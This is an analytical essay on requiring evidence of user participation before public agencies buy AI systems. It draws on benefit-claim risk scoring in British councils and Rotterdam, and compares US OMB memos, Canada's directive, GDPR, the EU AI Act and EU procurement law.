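# Making demonstrated user participation a condition of public AI procurement

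## What would it mean to make user participation a condition of buying AI?

A participation requirement bars a public agency from buying, approving or deploying an AI system without evidence that the system's users took part in decisions about it. To count as taking part, users must have had some chance of changing whether the agency buys the system, what the system does or how staff use it. Giving an opinion is not enough on its own. The evidence is a participation record, a set of documents showing who took part, when, what they said and what changed.

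A participation requirement could apply to an ordinary purchase such as software that ranks benefit claims for checking. British councils pay housing benefit to people on low incomes and have to verify each claim. In April 2012 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) let all councils match the depth of their checks to the risk of fraud or error, according to its *Local Authority Insight Survey*. Cherwell District Council, in Oxfordshire, has done so since November 2017, and its *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2025) describes the procedure. The software uses a new claimant's household, income and capital details to score the claim as low, medium or high risk in real time, and claimants with higher scores have to supply more evidence. The council cites a DWP estimate that about 55% of claims will score low, 25% medium and 20% high. When it proposed the policy in 2017, the council consulted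 its own officers but held no formal consultation with residents. If a participation requirement had covered claimants, the council would have had to involve them before going ahead.

### What users can still change at each stage

How much claimants in Cherwell could have changed would have depended on when the council brought them in. A purchase starts with defining a need. In *11 planning and procurement strategy tips*, the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that advises governments on buying, recommends that agencies state the problem and the outcomes they want in plain language, and decide early whether to take an off-the-shelf product, customise one or build their own. At this stage claimants could have objected to any scoring of claims, or argued that slow payments came from a bad form and not from too much checking. They might also have accepted the plan. The council's stated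 alternative was to demand full evidence from everybody, which would have slowed payments generally, and plenty of claimants would presumably have liked that less.

The agency then asks vendors what they could supply, often through a request for information, before it commits to anything. Open Contracting Partnership's *Your role as a procurement officer* pairs this step with research among beneficiaries and end users. Users would find it harder to stop the purchase at this stage, but they can still influence what the agency looks for, such as whether the vendor can leave out a particular data field or whether a caseworker can overrule a score.

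The agency puts such wishes in writing in the tender, which includes a specification, the criteria for judging bids and usually a draft contract. Vendors have little reason to supply anything these documents omit. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which deals with AI in public spaces, proposes that contracts list forbidden uses as well as intended ones. It also proposes that they specify whom to recruit for participation, how to run the sessions and what to pay participants, which would make participation a contractual obligation for the vendor.

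When the agency awards the contract, it chooses among the bids it has received. Claimants and caseworkers could try the competing products and help score them, but they could not get a feature that no bidder offers. Much of what an agency might call involvement at this stage is usability testing, which means watching people try a product to find design faults, without asking them whether the product should exist.

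Contract management begins once the system is running. The thresholds, evidence lists and instructions to staff can still be changed, and people now have experience of the system. Cherwell's policy provides for monthly monitoring of the share of claims in each risk category and the fraud and error that staff find in each. The council can judge from those figures whether the score picks out the right claims. The figures don't show how long honest claimants with high scores spent hunting for documents, or whether some gave up, but claimants could tell the council.

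Renewal gives a council the chance, at least on paper, to reconsider whether to have the system at all. Cherwell's councillors must approve the policy every year, and Cherwell District Council's *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2026) records that they did so again in March 2026. In a similar review in Reading, the minutes in Reading Borough Council's *Housing Benefit & Council Tax Support Scheme* show councillors asking how the savings compared with the cost of the software, and whether fraud was really more common among claims with high scores. The manager responsible did not have the answers to hand, but the committee noted the continued use of the scoring anyway and asked for the answers to follow. The council had also withheld the policy from publication, so a claimant would have struggled to object to anything specific in it. Sometimes a system ends because the vendor withdraws it.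 Gedling Borough Council dropped its scoring after the supplier gave notice that the service would end in October 2021.

A rule that only tells agencies to involve users lets the agencies decide at what stage to do it, and the easiest choice is to show users a nearly finished product.

### Who the users are

"User" can mean several groups of people, so a participation condition also has to say which ones it covers. Open Contracting Partnership's *Who to involve* distinguishes the buyer (the department that wants the system) from the procurement officer who runs the purchase, and treats end users and the public as two further groups. For AI that judges people, it helps to divide users into operators and affected people. An operator is a public employee who works with the system, such as a benefits caseworker. An affected person is someone the system's output is about or affects, such as a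 claimant, who may never see the system. The wider community consists of residents and taxpayers, some of whom will claim benefits one day.

The interests of buyers, operators and claimants diverge once the software ranks claims. The buyer wants staff to spend their limited time on the reviews most likely to change an entitlement. *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch* (DWP, 2020) reports that in a 2019 pilot of DWP's risk model for existing housing benefit claims, run with 16 councils, 64% of reviews of high-risk cases led to a change in entitlement, against 22% for medium-risk cases. That is a good result for the buyer, but roughly one in three of the high-risk claimants went through a review that changed nothing. Operators save paperwork on low-risk claims, and may care most about being able to use their own judgement. Claimants' interests also differ from one another, because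 those with low scores get their money sooner while those with high scores have to prove their entitlement.

Rotterdam went further than the British councils. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a machine-learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to rank every welfare recipient, and referred the top tenth for investigation. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, found that the model drew on 315 inputs, including language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments of recipients. So the system already used its operators' opinions as evidence about the people it affected. A caseworker invited to improve the model might well have asked the city to give those assessments more weight, while a recipient might have asked the city to remove them. The city stopped using the model in early 2022. It later abandoned an improved version because it could not rule out bias,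 according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*.

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested whether other people could speak for claimants. In the study, 987 Americans considered a series of imaginary AI systems that decided claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejected more people, and rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Claimants were 5.9 points less favourable to the AI than non-claimants. Among 1,462 people in the UK, about half of them claimants, the gap was 5.7 points. Non-claimants asked to guess claimants' answers guessed too high, by 4.2 points in the UK, even though they were paid for accuracy. Knowing claimants, or having claimed other benefits in the past, made no detectable difference.

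These gaps are modest on a scale of 100, and the non-claimants were members of the public, not caseworkers. Still, the result gives little reason to think that familiarity with claimants is enough to represent them. A third experiment, in which 800 Americans chose between two AI systems, was less clear, since non-claimants reacted more strongly than claimants at the highest error rates. Claimants may differ from non-claimants less in how they think a system should trade speed against error than in whether they think AI should decide at all. If so, involving claimants only after the agency has settled that question would miss their main objection.

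### From informing to shared control

Even when the right people take part at the right stage, they may have no influence. The standard way to describe how much they have comes from Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks eight forms of involvement by how much power citizens hold over the result. On the two lowest rungs (manipulation and therapy), officials try to educate or "cure" the participants. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because citizens may hear, speak and finally advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens gain power on the top three rungs, where they negotiate with officials (partnership), hold most of the decision-making seats (delegated power) or have full control (citizen control).

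Cherwell told residents about its policy, which counts as informing. A survey of claimants would have been consultation, and a claimants' panel whose advice the council could overrule would have been placation. Partnership would have required the council to negotiate the evidence rules with claimants or their representatives.

Arnstein complained that consultation on its own gives officials "the evidence that they have gone through the required motions". This fairly describes box-ticking, meaning activity that produces the required record but could not have changed the decision. In New Haven, officials asked a meeting of 300 residents for a show of hands on whether they favoured a health clinic, and presented this as participation in planning. Consultation can change a plan, but there is no assurance that it will. Planners in Denver had assumed that residents needed consumer education because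 local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shops gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

Arnstein also warned that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc, and that a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs. The ladder leaves out other things that matter in software. Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, report a scheme by Tom Erickson of Apple that measures users' control over design decisions, but also how directly they deal with the designers, how long they are involved, and how much of the system their involvement covers. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, judge that current AI practice usually leaves users at informing or consultation at best.

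Workers gained something closer to partnership in Norway, where the Iron and Metal Workers' Union began a project in 1971 with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard on what its members should demand when employers introduced computers. According to *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994), the project had produced textbooks, training programmes and technology agreements between unions and employers by mid-1973. Lecture notes from the University of Oslo (2022) trace the participation duty in Norway's Working Environment Act back to these agreements. Participatory design, the practice of designing systems together with the people who will use them, grew out of this work. Its first participants had a union behind them and, as Kuhn and Winograd stress, labour agreements that guaranteed them significant control over the outcome. These workers had bargained for their position before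 it became law. A procurement rule for benefit claimants would have to create that position, since claimants seldom have an organisation with comparable leverage.

Groups of users also had conflicting interests in the Scandinavian projects. In the UTOPIA project (1981–84), researchers and a graphical workers' union designed a system for newspaper page make-up, using paper boxes and drawings as mock-ups because the workers found formal specifications too abstract. Bjerknes and Bratteteig argue that the project served skilled printers at the expense of women and unskilled men in the same workplace, such as the typists who keyed in journalists' text. The vendor ran short of capital and never completed a commercial version, so the printers did not get the finished product.

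### Why procurement, and what the proposal assumes

Unions could bargain with employers, but the public has no comparable way to bargain when an agency buys software. Connected by Data's *Principles for Public Participation in AI Procurement* (October 2025) starts from the complaint that key decisions often happen "behind closed doors". Ismael Peña-López interviewed ten practitioners for ICTlogy's *Meaningful Stakeholder Engagement in Public Procurement for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and likewise describes engagement as often ad hoc or limited to consultation without real influence.

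Davies, in *Making the case for public participation in AI procurement*, written for Connected by Data in September 2025, gives three reasons for involving the public at the point of purchase. First, AI is an emerging technology with uncertain benefits and harms, so a public body needs to hear from the different groups that may gain or lose, and its buying power can still shape what vendors make. Second, AI is like infrastructure in that other services come to depend on it, and a public body that has not planned its exit may become locked in to one vendor. Third, AI can displace human agency. When social workers keep case notes by hand, staff, clients and managers can negotiate a change of practice among themselves, but once the authority has built the workflow into software, the route to change may narrow to "management through the technology contract". Davies wants involvement to be proportionate,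 and thinks much of the argument applies to public buying in general.

The second and third reasons seem to me-too products as much as to novel ones, and they support early involvement. The first pulls partly in the other direction, because if nobody knows what a system will do, claimants do not know either, and may have more to contribute after six months of use. In any case, all three are reasons for involving people. Whether an agency will do it properly because a rule compels it is a separate matter. To recommend a participation requirement on the ground that it improves public AI, one has to accept four claims:

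1. A public buyer may lawfully refuse to go ahead without evidence of participation.
2. Agencies and vendors follow the rule, and do not ignore it or route purchases around it.
3. Following the rule yields genuine participation, and not only a participation record.
4. Genuine participation leads to better systems, or to better decisions about whether to have them.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Statutes and court rulings bear on the first. The second can be tested by counting the purchases that fell under a rule and checking how many complied. Full compliance would still prove little about the third, because an agency can file accurate minutes of a meeting that could not have changed anything. The fourth requires comparing projects with and without participation. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) want to explore participation terms in vendor contracts, but in *Emerging Practices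 in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* they acknowledge "limited evidence" that participatory design leads to responsible AI. Even a favourable comparison might not apply to mandatory participation. If managers in the successful projects involved users because they wanted to, the same methods may do less for an agency that is forced to adopt them.

Not everyone who supports a participation requirement needs the fourth claim. In 1977, Scandinavian researchers listed two practical reasons for user participation: designers learn more about the work, and users form realistic expectations and resist less. They also listed a third reason, that people have a right to take part in decisions likely to affect their work. Someone who extends that right to benefit claimants can support the requirement even if the software turns out no better. But they have even more reason to insist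 on the third claim, because participation that exists only on paper would not honour the right.

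## Which existing rules already ask governments to involve users?

Several of the national and European rules compared here require or encourage agencies to hear from users, but none makes a purchase depend on proof that users took part. The rules differ in which agencies they cover, whom those agencies have to hear from and when, what record they keep, and what happens if they do nothing. Small changes in wording can greatly alter the duty, as they did in the United States when the government rewrote its rule in 2025.

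### From consulting communities to offering a feedback option

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for US federal agencies, issued the stronger version in March 2024. Its *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights. Before using such a system, agencies "must consult affected communities, including underserved communities". They also had to seek feedback from the wider public "where appropriate". On the natural reading, that qualification applied only to the wider public, so an agency could not decide that consulting claimants was unnecessary.

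Agencies had to consult people on both the system and its safeguards, including how people could opt out. In fraud prevention, where consulting the targeted individual may be impractical, OMB suggested consulting a representative group. If an agency concluded from the feedback that the AI would do more harm than good, it "should not use the AI".

An agency could satisfy M-24-10 with very little consultation. It had to take "appropriate steps" to get input from the people affected, but it could choose the method. OMB suggested six, including public hearings, outreach to federal employee groups and unions, and usability testing, so an agency might have watched a few claimants use an online form and counted that as consultation. The agency had to let the feedback inform its decisions, but it alone made them. Operators had a weaker position than affected people, since OMB mentioned their feedback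 mainly as something agencies should consider in testing. M-24-10 did not require consultation for AI that affected only people's safety.

Agencies had to comply by December 2024. OMB withdrew the memo four months later, leaving little time to learn whether the duty worked. Its replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, keeps a similar heading in section 4(b)(vii), "Consult and Incorporate Feedback from End Users and the Public". It requires agencies to "provide an option for end users and the public to submit feedback", where appropriate, and to use the feedback they receive.

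The sentence no longer mentions affected communities, and "where appropriate" now qualifies the whole duty. More importantly, the agency no longer has to approach anyone and can just put a form on its website. The memo does not define "end users", a phrase that in software often means the staff who operate a product. Claimants can still respond as members of the public.

Section 8 of M-25-21 recommends ways of getting public input, without requiring any of them:

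- usability testing
- general requests for comment, such as a notice in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) or a feedback sheet with open-ended questions
- customer feedback collected after a transaction
- public hearings or meetings
- any other transparent process that seeks the views of affected groups in a meaningful, accessible and effective way

This list is nearly the same as the one in M-24-10, but it leaves out outreach to employee groups and unions. In a footnote, OMB encourages agencies to check whether a consultation needs its clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs how agencies collect information from the public. An agency that surveys claimants properly may therefore have more paperwork than one that puts up a comment box.

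OMB also removed two duties that indirectly supported consultation. M-24-10 required agencies to tell people when AI had led to an adverse decision about them and, where practicable, to let them choose a human alternative. Neither duty is among the seven minimum practices in M-25-21, although people should still be able to appeal and get a human review "when appropriate". Claimants who don't know that software flagged their claims are unlikely to give feedback on it.

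### How an agency can avoid the step

The feedback duty in M-25-21 applies only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that this includes systems that determine continued eligibility for benefits or detect benefit fraud. The presumption might cover a federal counterpart of Cherwell's risk scoring, but an official can rebut it in writing. The official could argue that a score that determines how much evidence a claimant must send does not itself decide the claim. The duty does not apply to national security systems or the intelligence agencies.

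Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices on four conditions:

1. The pilot is of limited scale and duration.
2. The agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
3. People who may interact with the AI can opt in and out where possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
4. The agency applies the minimum practices anyway where practicable.

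OMB does not limit how many people a pilot can involve or how long it can run. The exemption makes sense for testing, because an agency can learn from a small trial before it takes on the full duties. But it is awkward for participation, because a pilot is when users have some experience of the system and the agency has not yet committed to it.

For systems beyond the pilot stage, the chief AI officer can waive a practice after assessing the particular system in writing and finding that the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably hamper the agency's critical work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. Because these terms are fairly demanding for a practice as light as a feedback option, an agency that would rather not offer one would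 find it easier to judge that feedback is not appropriate for the system.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they had implemented the minimum practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This is the strictest written consequence in any of the rules compared here, and it applies to a missing feedback option as well as a missing safety test. But an agency that deems feedback inappropriate is not in breach for omitting it, so it does not have to stop using the AI on those grounds. OMB also states that the memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who was not consulted cannot enforce it.

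The required paperwork would also reveal little about user participation. Agencies must complete an impact assessment, a structured document on a system's likely effects and safeguards, before high-impact AI goes live. OMB lists seven things the assessment must contain, including expected benefits, data quality, costs and an independent review by someone within the agency, but what users said isn't on the list. The agency must be ready to show that it has a feedback process, though it doesn't have to compile a record of participation.

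### What reaches the vendor

A separate memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers AI purchases. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to existing contracts that agencies renew or extend after that. Agencies must assemble a team of officials for each AI purchase. OMB's examples of useful expertise range from cybersecurity to civil rights, but they do not mention the staff who will operate the system. The team is internal, so claimants have no place on it.

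Two provisions could make user involvement part of a contract. The first is compulsory and requires contracts to ensure compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices for high-impact uses, which include the feedback option. A vendor might therefore have to build in a feedback function or pass complaints on. But this duty still requires as little as it does in M-25-21, because the contract can only pass on the agency's own obligations.

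The second provision is more specific but optional. Where practicable, agencies "should consider" contract terms for gathering and using feedback from end users, programme managers and other stakeholders, so that the vendor can keep improving the system's performance. OMB places this advice under contract administration, which comes after the award, so users may help improve the system but get no say in whether the agency buys it.

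M-24-10 had not closed this gap, because agencies did not have to follow its minimum practices while they used an AI product solely to decide whether to acquire it. This exemption spared them a full consultation for every product they tried, but it also let them choose a vendor before consulting affected communities.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared contracts, has since written a standard AI clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data passes through it. The clause would not normally cover conventional software that scores benefit claims. Contractors' duties include vetting their subcontractors and reporting material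 violations within 72 hours. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) adds that contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards. Neither account mentions a duty to involve operators or affected people.

GSA did let outsiders influence the clause itself. In June 2026, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments on a draft and announced listening sessions. GSA received more than 75 comments, including critical ones from industry, and Will reports several changes in the final text, including a cap on the decommissioning costs contractors owe if the government terminates a contract for cause. Vendors had and used a real chance to change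 the rule, but the rule does not appear to give users a similar chance when an agency buys under it.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's rules define the systems they cover more broadly than US rules do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments that use automation in administrative decisions about clients, and covers systems built or bought since April 2020. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. A Canadian department therefore could not avoid the directive, as a US agency might avoid its own rules, by pointing out that a system's score was only one step toward a decision.

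The version of the directive before the 2025 revision required departments to consult two groups: their own lawyers, from the concept stage, and qualified experts, who had to review any system with moderate or higher impact. Clients would receive notice, explanations and a route of appeal, but departments did not have to consult them about the system.

Departments must complete a questionnaire that covers client involvement at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, and then publish the results. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out the revised questions. A department states at the design stage whether it will engage various groups, and before production whether it has. The external options include "Clients or their representatives" and "Bargaining agents" (unions), alongside industry, academia and seven others. The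 department must also describe how it identified clients' needs, and any trade-offs it considered between their interests and the programme's objectives.

The consultation section of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in October 2025, also covers when the consultations took place, whether they revealed concerns and how the department will document and address the feedback. Departments should be ready to supply documentary evidence on request. Of the binding rules compared here, this one comes closest to requiring a participation record. However, the record may show that a department consulted its lawyers and an industry group but no clients. A department can also answer "no" and proceed, because the requirement before production is to complete the questionnaire.

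The answers affect the score only slightly. Risk questions produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points. Questions about what the department is doing to reduce the risks are worth up to 75 points, including 10 for consultation. If the department earns at least 60 of those 75 points (80%), the tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score. A department with no points for consultation can still earn the other 65 and receive the full deduction.

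Consultation does matter to a department that has between 50 and 59 points from the other questions, because the extra 10 can bring it up to the threshold for a deduction from its impact score. Suppose its system has a raw impact score of 88, or 52% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III (high impact). The deduction lowers the score to about 75, or 44%, which is Level II (moderate impact). Under the directive's earlier text, a Level III system needed a human to make the final decision and the department's most senior official to approve its operation, while a Level II system needed neither. So consultation can reduce the safeguards a department has to apply, whether or not the people it consulted wanted that.

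The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed stronger monitoring. Before a system went into production, a senior official would send the Secretariat a signed summary stating that the system's use was fair, effective, transparent and compliant. The proposal was probably adopted in some form, because the October 2025 guidance refers to a second reporting duty with the same subsection number. The signature would give the Secretariat a named person to hold responsible, but the summary as proposed would not specifically confirm that users had been involved.

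### Europe's "where appropriate"

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has imposed a duty to consult since 2018. An organisation must assess the impact before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. Article 35(9) also requires it to seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives, "where appropriate", but not at the expense of commercial or public interests or the security of the processing. The UK kept this provision after leaving the EU, so it can apply to a council that scores benefit claims.

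European data protection authorities tightened the duty somewhat in their 2017 guidelines, which say an organisation should record its reasons if it decides not to seek views or goes against the views it receives. M-25-21 has no equivalent provision. A regulator can also act against an organisation that breaches Article 35, although national law may protect public bodies from fines. But it concerns the processing of personal data, and an agency may comply without asking whether it should buy the product.

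The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals more directly with AI but requires less consultation. Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI, including systems for deciding eligibility for essential public benefits. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and notify a national authority of the results, but they do not have to consult those groups. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says they "could involve" representatives of affected people, independent experts and civil society organisations, but a recital can only guide interpretation and creates no duty of its own.

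The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating position would have required most organisations using high-risk AI to involve representatives of affected groups in the assessment as far as possible, and to allow six weeks for responses. Negotiations with the member states reduced that duty to the recital. Parliament had also proposed that employers consult workers' representatives, with a view to reaching agreement, before using high-risk AI at work. The final Article 26(7) only requires employers to inform the representatives and the affected workers, which is a rung below consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

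Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as those that decide on benefits. The postponement would have delayed the deadline for agencies' assessments without giving affected groups a right to contribute to them.

### Charters and voluntary methods

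Commitments that carry no penalty tend to promise broader involvement. Government agencies that signed New Zealand's Algorithm Charter in 2020 committed to engaging actively with people who have an interest in their algorithms and consulting those affected. That commitment is not qualified by "where appropriate", but agencies apply the charter according to their own rating of the risk, and an agency that consults nobody faces no set consequence. Australia's federal policy, in the version that took effect in December 2025, relies on agencies' own impact assessments, which include a prompt about consulting affected groups.

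In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Stakeholder engagement is a separate component of the method, alongside risk analysis and mitigation, so that affected people can help identify harms the assessors would miss. Governments may use HUDERIA or choose another method.

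### How close any of them comes to a condition of purchase

| Rule | Who is bound | Who must be heard | Stage | Evidence kept | If nothing is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (US, 2024–25) | Federal agencies using rights-impacting AI | Affected communities; the public where appropriate | Design, development and use | Impact assessment naming the groups most affected | Agency may not use the AI without a waiver |
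| M-25-21 (US) | Federal agencies using high-impact AI | End users and the public, through a feedback option where appropriate | Design, development and use | Proof that the practice is in place | Agency must stop using the AI, unless it has a waiver |
| M-25-22 (US) | Federal agencies buying AI | End users and others, if the agency chooses | After award | Contract terms, if any | No consequence for omitting the optional terms |
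| Canada's directive and questionnaire | Federal departments automating decisions | Lawyers and experts; the questionnaire also asks about clients | Start of design and before production | Published answers | Fewer points, and possibly a higher impact level |
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Organisations planning high-risk data processing | People whose data it is, where appropriate | Before processing | Assessment, with reasons for not asking | Regulator can act |
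| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private ones using high-risk AI | Nobody; the preamble suggests affected groups | Before first use | Assessment, with results notified to an authority | No consequence for not consulting |
| Algorithm Charter (New Zealand) | Agencies that signed | People affected | Not fixed | Not fixed | No set penalty |
| HUDERIA | Nobody | Affected people, as appropriate | During the assessment | Depends on the user | No penalty |

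M-24-10 came closest to requiring participation, because it named affected communities and made consulting them a condition of using the system. But it required only consultation, and an agency could buy the system first. Canada has the better record of consultation, but it lets a department proceed without consulting any clients. The US has the firmer consequence for failing to consult, but it lets an agency decide that feedback is inappropriate. Some US cities go further for surveillance equipment, which they may not buy without public review.

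The binding duties to hear users apply to using a system or processing data, not to awarding the contract. This makes some sense because the same product can be harmless in one office and dangerous in another, and the agency may not know every use when it buys. But it also lets an agency sign a contract for several years before hearing from any users. If users then object to the system being used at all, the agency has to weigh their objection against the cost of ending the contract.

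## Does procurement law allow such a condition, and which purchases would escape it?

Procurement law lets an agency hear from users before it signs a contract. The law mostly regulates how a public buyer treats suppliers, and leaves the buyer to decide what it needs. Suppose Cherwell's councillors had resolved in 2017 not to seek bids for scoring software until claimants had helped decide whether the council should have any. Vendors would have had little to complain about, because none had a right to a contract.

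The rules on preparing a purchase also allow buyers to involve users. The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) governs larger public purchases in the member states. Its Article 40 lets buyers consult the market and take outside advice before they invite bids, as long as the advice does not distort competition. The UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, lets an authority develop its requirements with "suppliers and other persons", which can include claimants. If a vendor ran the workshops and then bid for the contract, the buyer would have to share what the vendor had learned with the other bidders, and exclude the vendor if nothing else could make the competition fair.

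A participation requirement that binds only the agency is therefore fairly safe legally. Difficulties begin when the agency wants evidence from vendors. It may well want some, because vendors design most of the product and decide how much of it a customer can change.

### Four places to put the requirement

A buyer can make demands of vendors in four parts of a purchase. In a tender for software that ranks benefit claims, a participation requirement could take these forms:

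- The technical specification describes what the buyer wants. It could require the vendor to work out the risk thresholds and evidence lists with claimants and caseworkers before the system goes live.
- The selection criteria test whether a supplier is fit to do the work. They could require experience of designing software with benefit claimants.
- The award criteria decide the winner among the acceptable bids. They could give points for a good plan to involve claimants and caseworkers.
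- The contract terms could oblige the winner to meet a claimants' panel every few months and respond to its proposals.

The specification is the strictest place to put the requirement, because a bid that does not meet it is rejected. Article 42 allows a specification to cover how a supplier makes or provides something, even if the process leaves no trace in the finished product. The process must be linked to the subject matter of the contract and proportionate to the contract's value and objectives, and the specification must not create unjustified obstacles to competition. The main difficulty is timing, because if the council demands that Oxfordshire claimants have already shaped the product, only a vendor that has worked in Oxfordshire can bid. The council could avoid this by accepting work with comparable claimants elsewhere, or by requiring the involvement to take place after the award.

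Article 42 already includes one duty to consider users' needs. When a purchase is intended for use by people, whether the public or the buyer's own staff, the specification must normally take account of accessibility for people with disabilities or design for all users. This duty concerns the product's features, so a vendor can meet it without consulting users. It also does little for a claimant whom the software scores in the background, because the claimant is not meant to use the software.

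Selection criteria leave less room for such a condition. Article 58 limits them to a supplier's standing to practise its trade, its finances, and its technical and professional ability, and the buyer may ask only for what the contract calls for. A council can fairly ask for experience of working with claimants if the contract includes that work. If the council plans to run the sessions itself, it would struggle to justify asking for that experience. The criterion also covers only the vendor's past work, so meeting it doesn't show that anyone will involve users this time.

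Award criteria are more flexible, and Article 67 lets buyers include social considerations among them. But a criterion that only gives points does not make participation a condition of purchase, because a vendor with no plan for involving claimants could score zero on it and still win on price. The council could prevent this by setting a minimum score, which would make the criterion a pass-or-fail test. The directive also requires buyers to be able to verify what bidders put in their tenders, and a promise to "engage meaningfully with stakeholders" would be hard to verify.

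One advantage of requiring participation through contract terms is that users can react to a system that exists. Article 70 allows such terms if the buyer links them to the subject matter and announces them in the tender documents. They take effect after the award, so the buyer can use them to delay the launch but not to block the purchase for lack of participation.

The limits on changing a contract also affect terms of this kind. If claimants persuade the council after a year that the software should do something quite different, the council may have to hold a new competition. Under the 2014 directive, a buyer can change a contract for goods or services without a new competition if the changes are worth no more than 10% of its original value, stay within an overall cap and leave the nature of the contract the same. It can make larger changes if the original contract clearly provided for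 them. A buyer that wants users to have real influence after the award therefore has to specify in the original contract which parts of the system they can alter.

### Why the link to the contract matters

All four routes depend on a link to the subject matter, meaning what the buyer is buying, as the tender defines it. For award criteria, the directive accepts a link to the goods or services in any respect and at any stage of their life cycle, including how the supplier produces them. Designing software is part of producing it, so a council that buys a scoring system can argue that claimants' involvement in the design is a characteristic of that system, just as organic farming is a characteristic of a vegetable.

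A requirement that vendors consult the public in general would be much more open to legal challenge. Recital 97 in the directive's preamble excludes criteria about general corporate policy, such as requiring bidders to have a policy on social or environmental responsibility. The requirement could also favour a company whose excellent public advisory board has never seen the software on offer over a small firm that has no board but spent months working on the product with caseworkers and claimants.

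The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made a similar distinction in 2012 in a case about coffee machines. The Dutch province of North Holland wanted its supplier to provide fairly traded coffee and tea and to meet "criteria of sustainability of purchases and socially responsible business". The court accepted that a buyer may give points for fair trade, even though it does not change the coffee itself. But it found the second requirement unlawful, partly because it was not a permissible test of a supplier's ability and partly because bidders could not tell what it required. It also ruled against the province for naming particular labels instead of listing the criteria behind them.

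Coffee is only an analogy, and a court could still find a participation requirement disproportionate. A vendor might argue that the council could run the sessions more cheaply itself, or that twelve workshops are too many for a small contract. The vendor would have more trouble arguing that the design process is unrelated to the product.

### What the EU's revision would change

In September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The proposal was before the European Parliament and the Council at the end of October. The law firm Jones Day, in *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*, expects adoption no earlier than late 2027. The regulation would apply two years after it enters into force, according to another law firm, Loyens & Loeff, in *From three Directives to one Regulation*. On this timetable,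 buyers will work under the 2014 rules until at least late 2029.

The proposal would still require a link to the subject matter. The Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *EU Public Procurement Act takes a step toward fairness* (2026) notes that the proposal recognises fair trade as a consideration where that link exists. A draft leaked before publication, which opens with the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, defined the link in more detail. It allowed an indirect link where a condition "specifically impacts" the preparation, production or another life-cycle stage of what the buyer is buying. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation* reads this as settling any remaining doubt about supply-chain criteria. If that wording becomes law, it should help a buyer that wants claimants involved in design. It might also count against token participation, because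 sessions that could not have changed the software would hardly have a specific impact on it.

Other parts of the proposal would make a participation condition easier to use in some ways and harder in others. Loyens & Loeff report that quality would normally have to make up at least 30% of a bid's score, so participation could count for more relative to price. The Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *NGOs, trade unions, social economy organisations and progressive businesses welcome progress* (2026) lists staff qualifications, innovation, environmental aims and a preference for European suppliers among the considerations that would compete for the same points. Buyers could no longer require earlier public-sector experience unless the complexity of the contract justified it, so a council would find it harder to ask for a record of work with benefit claimants. But it could change a contract by up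 to 15% of its value without a new procedure, which would make it slightly easier to act on what users ask for later.

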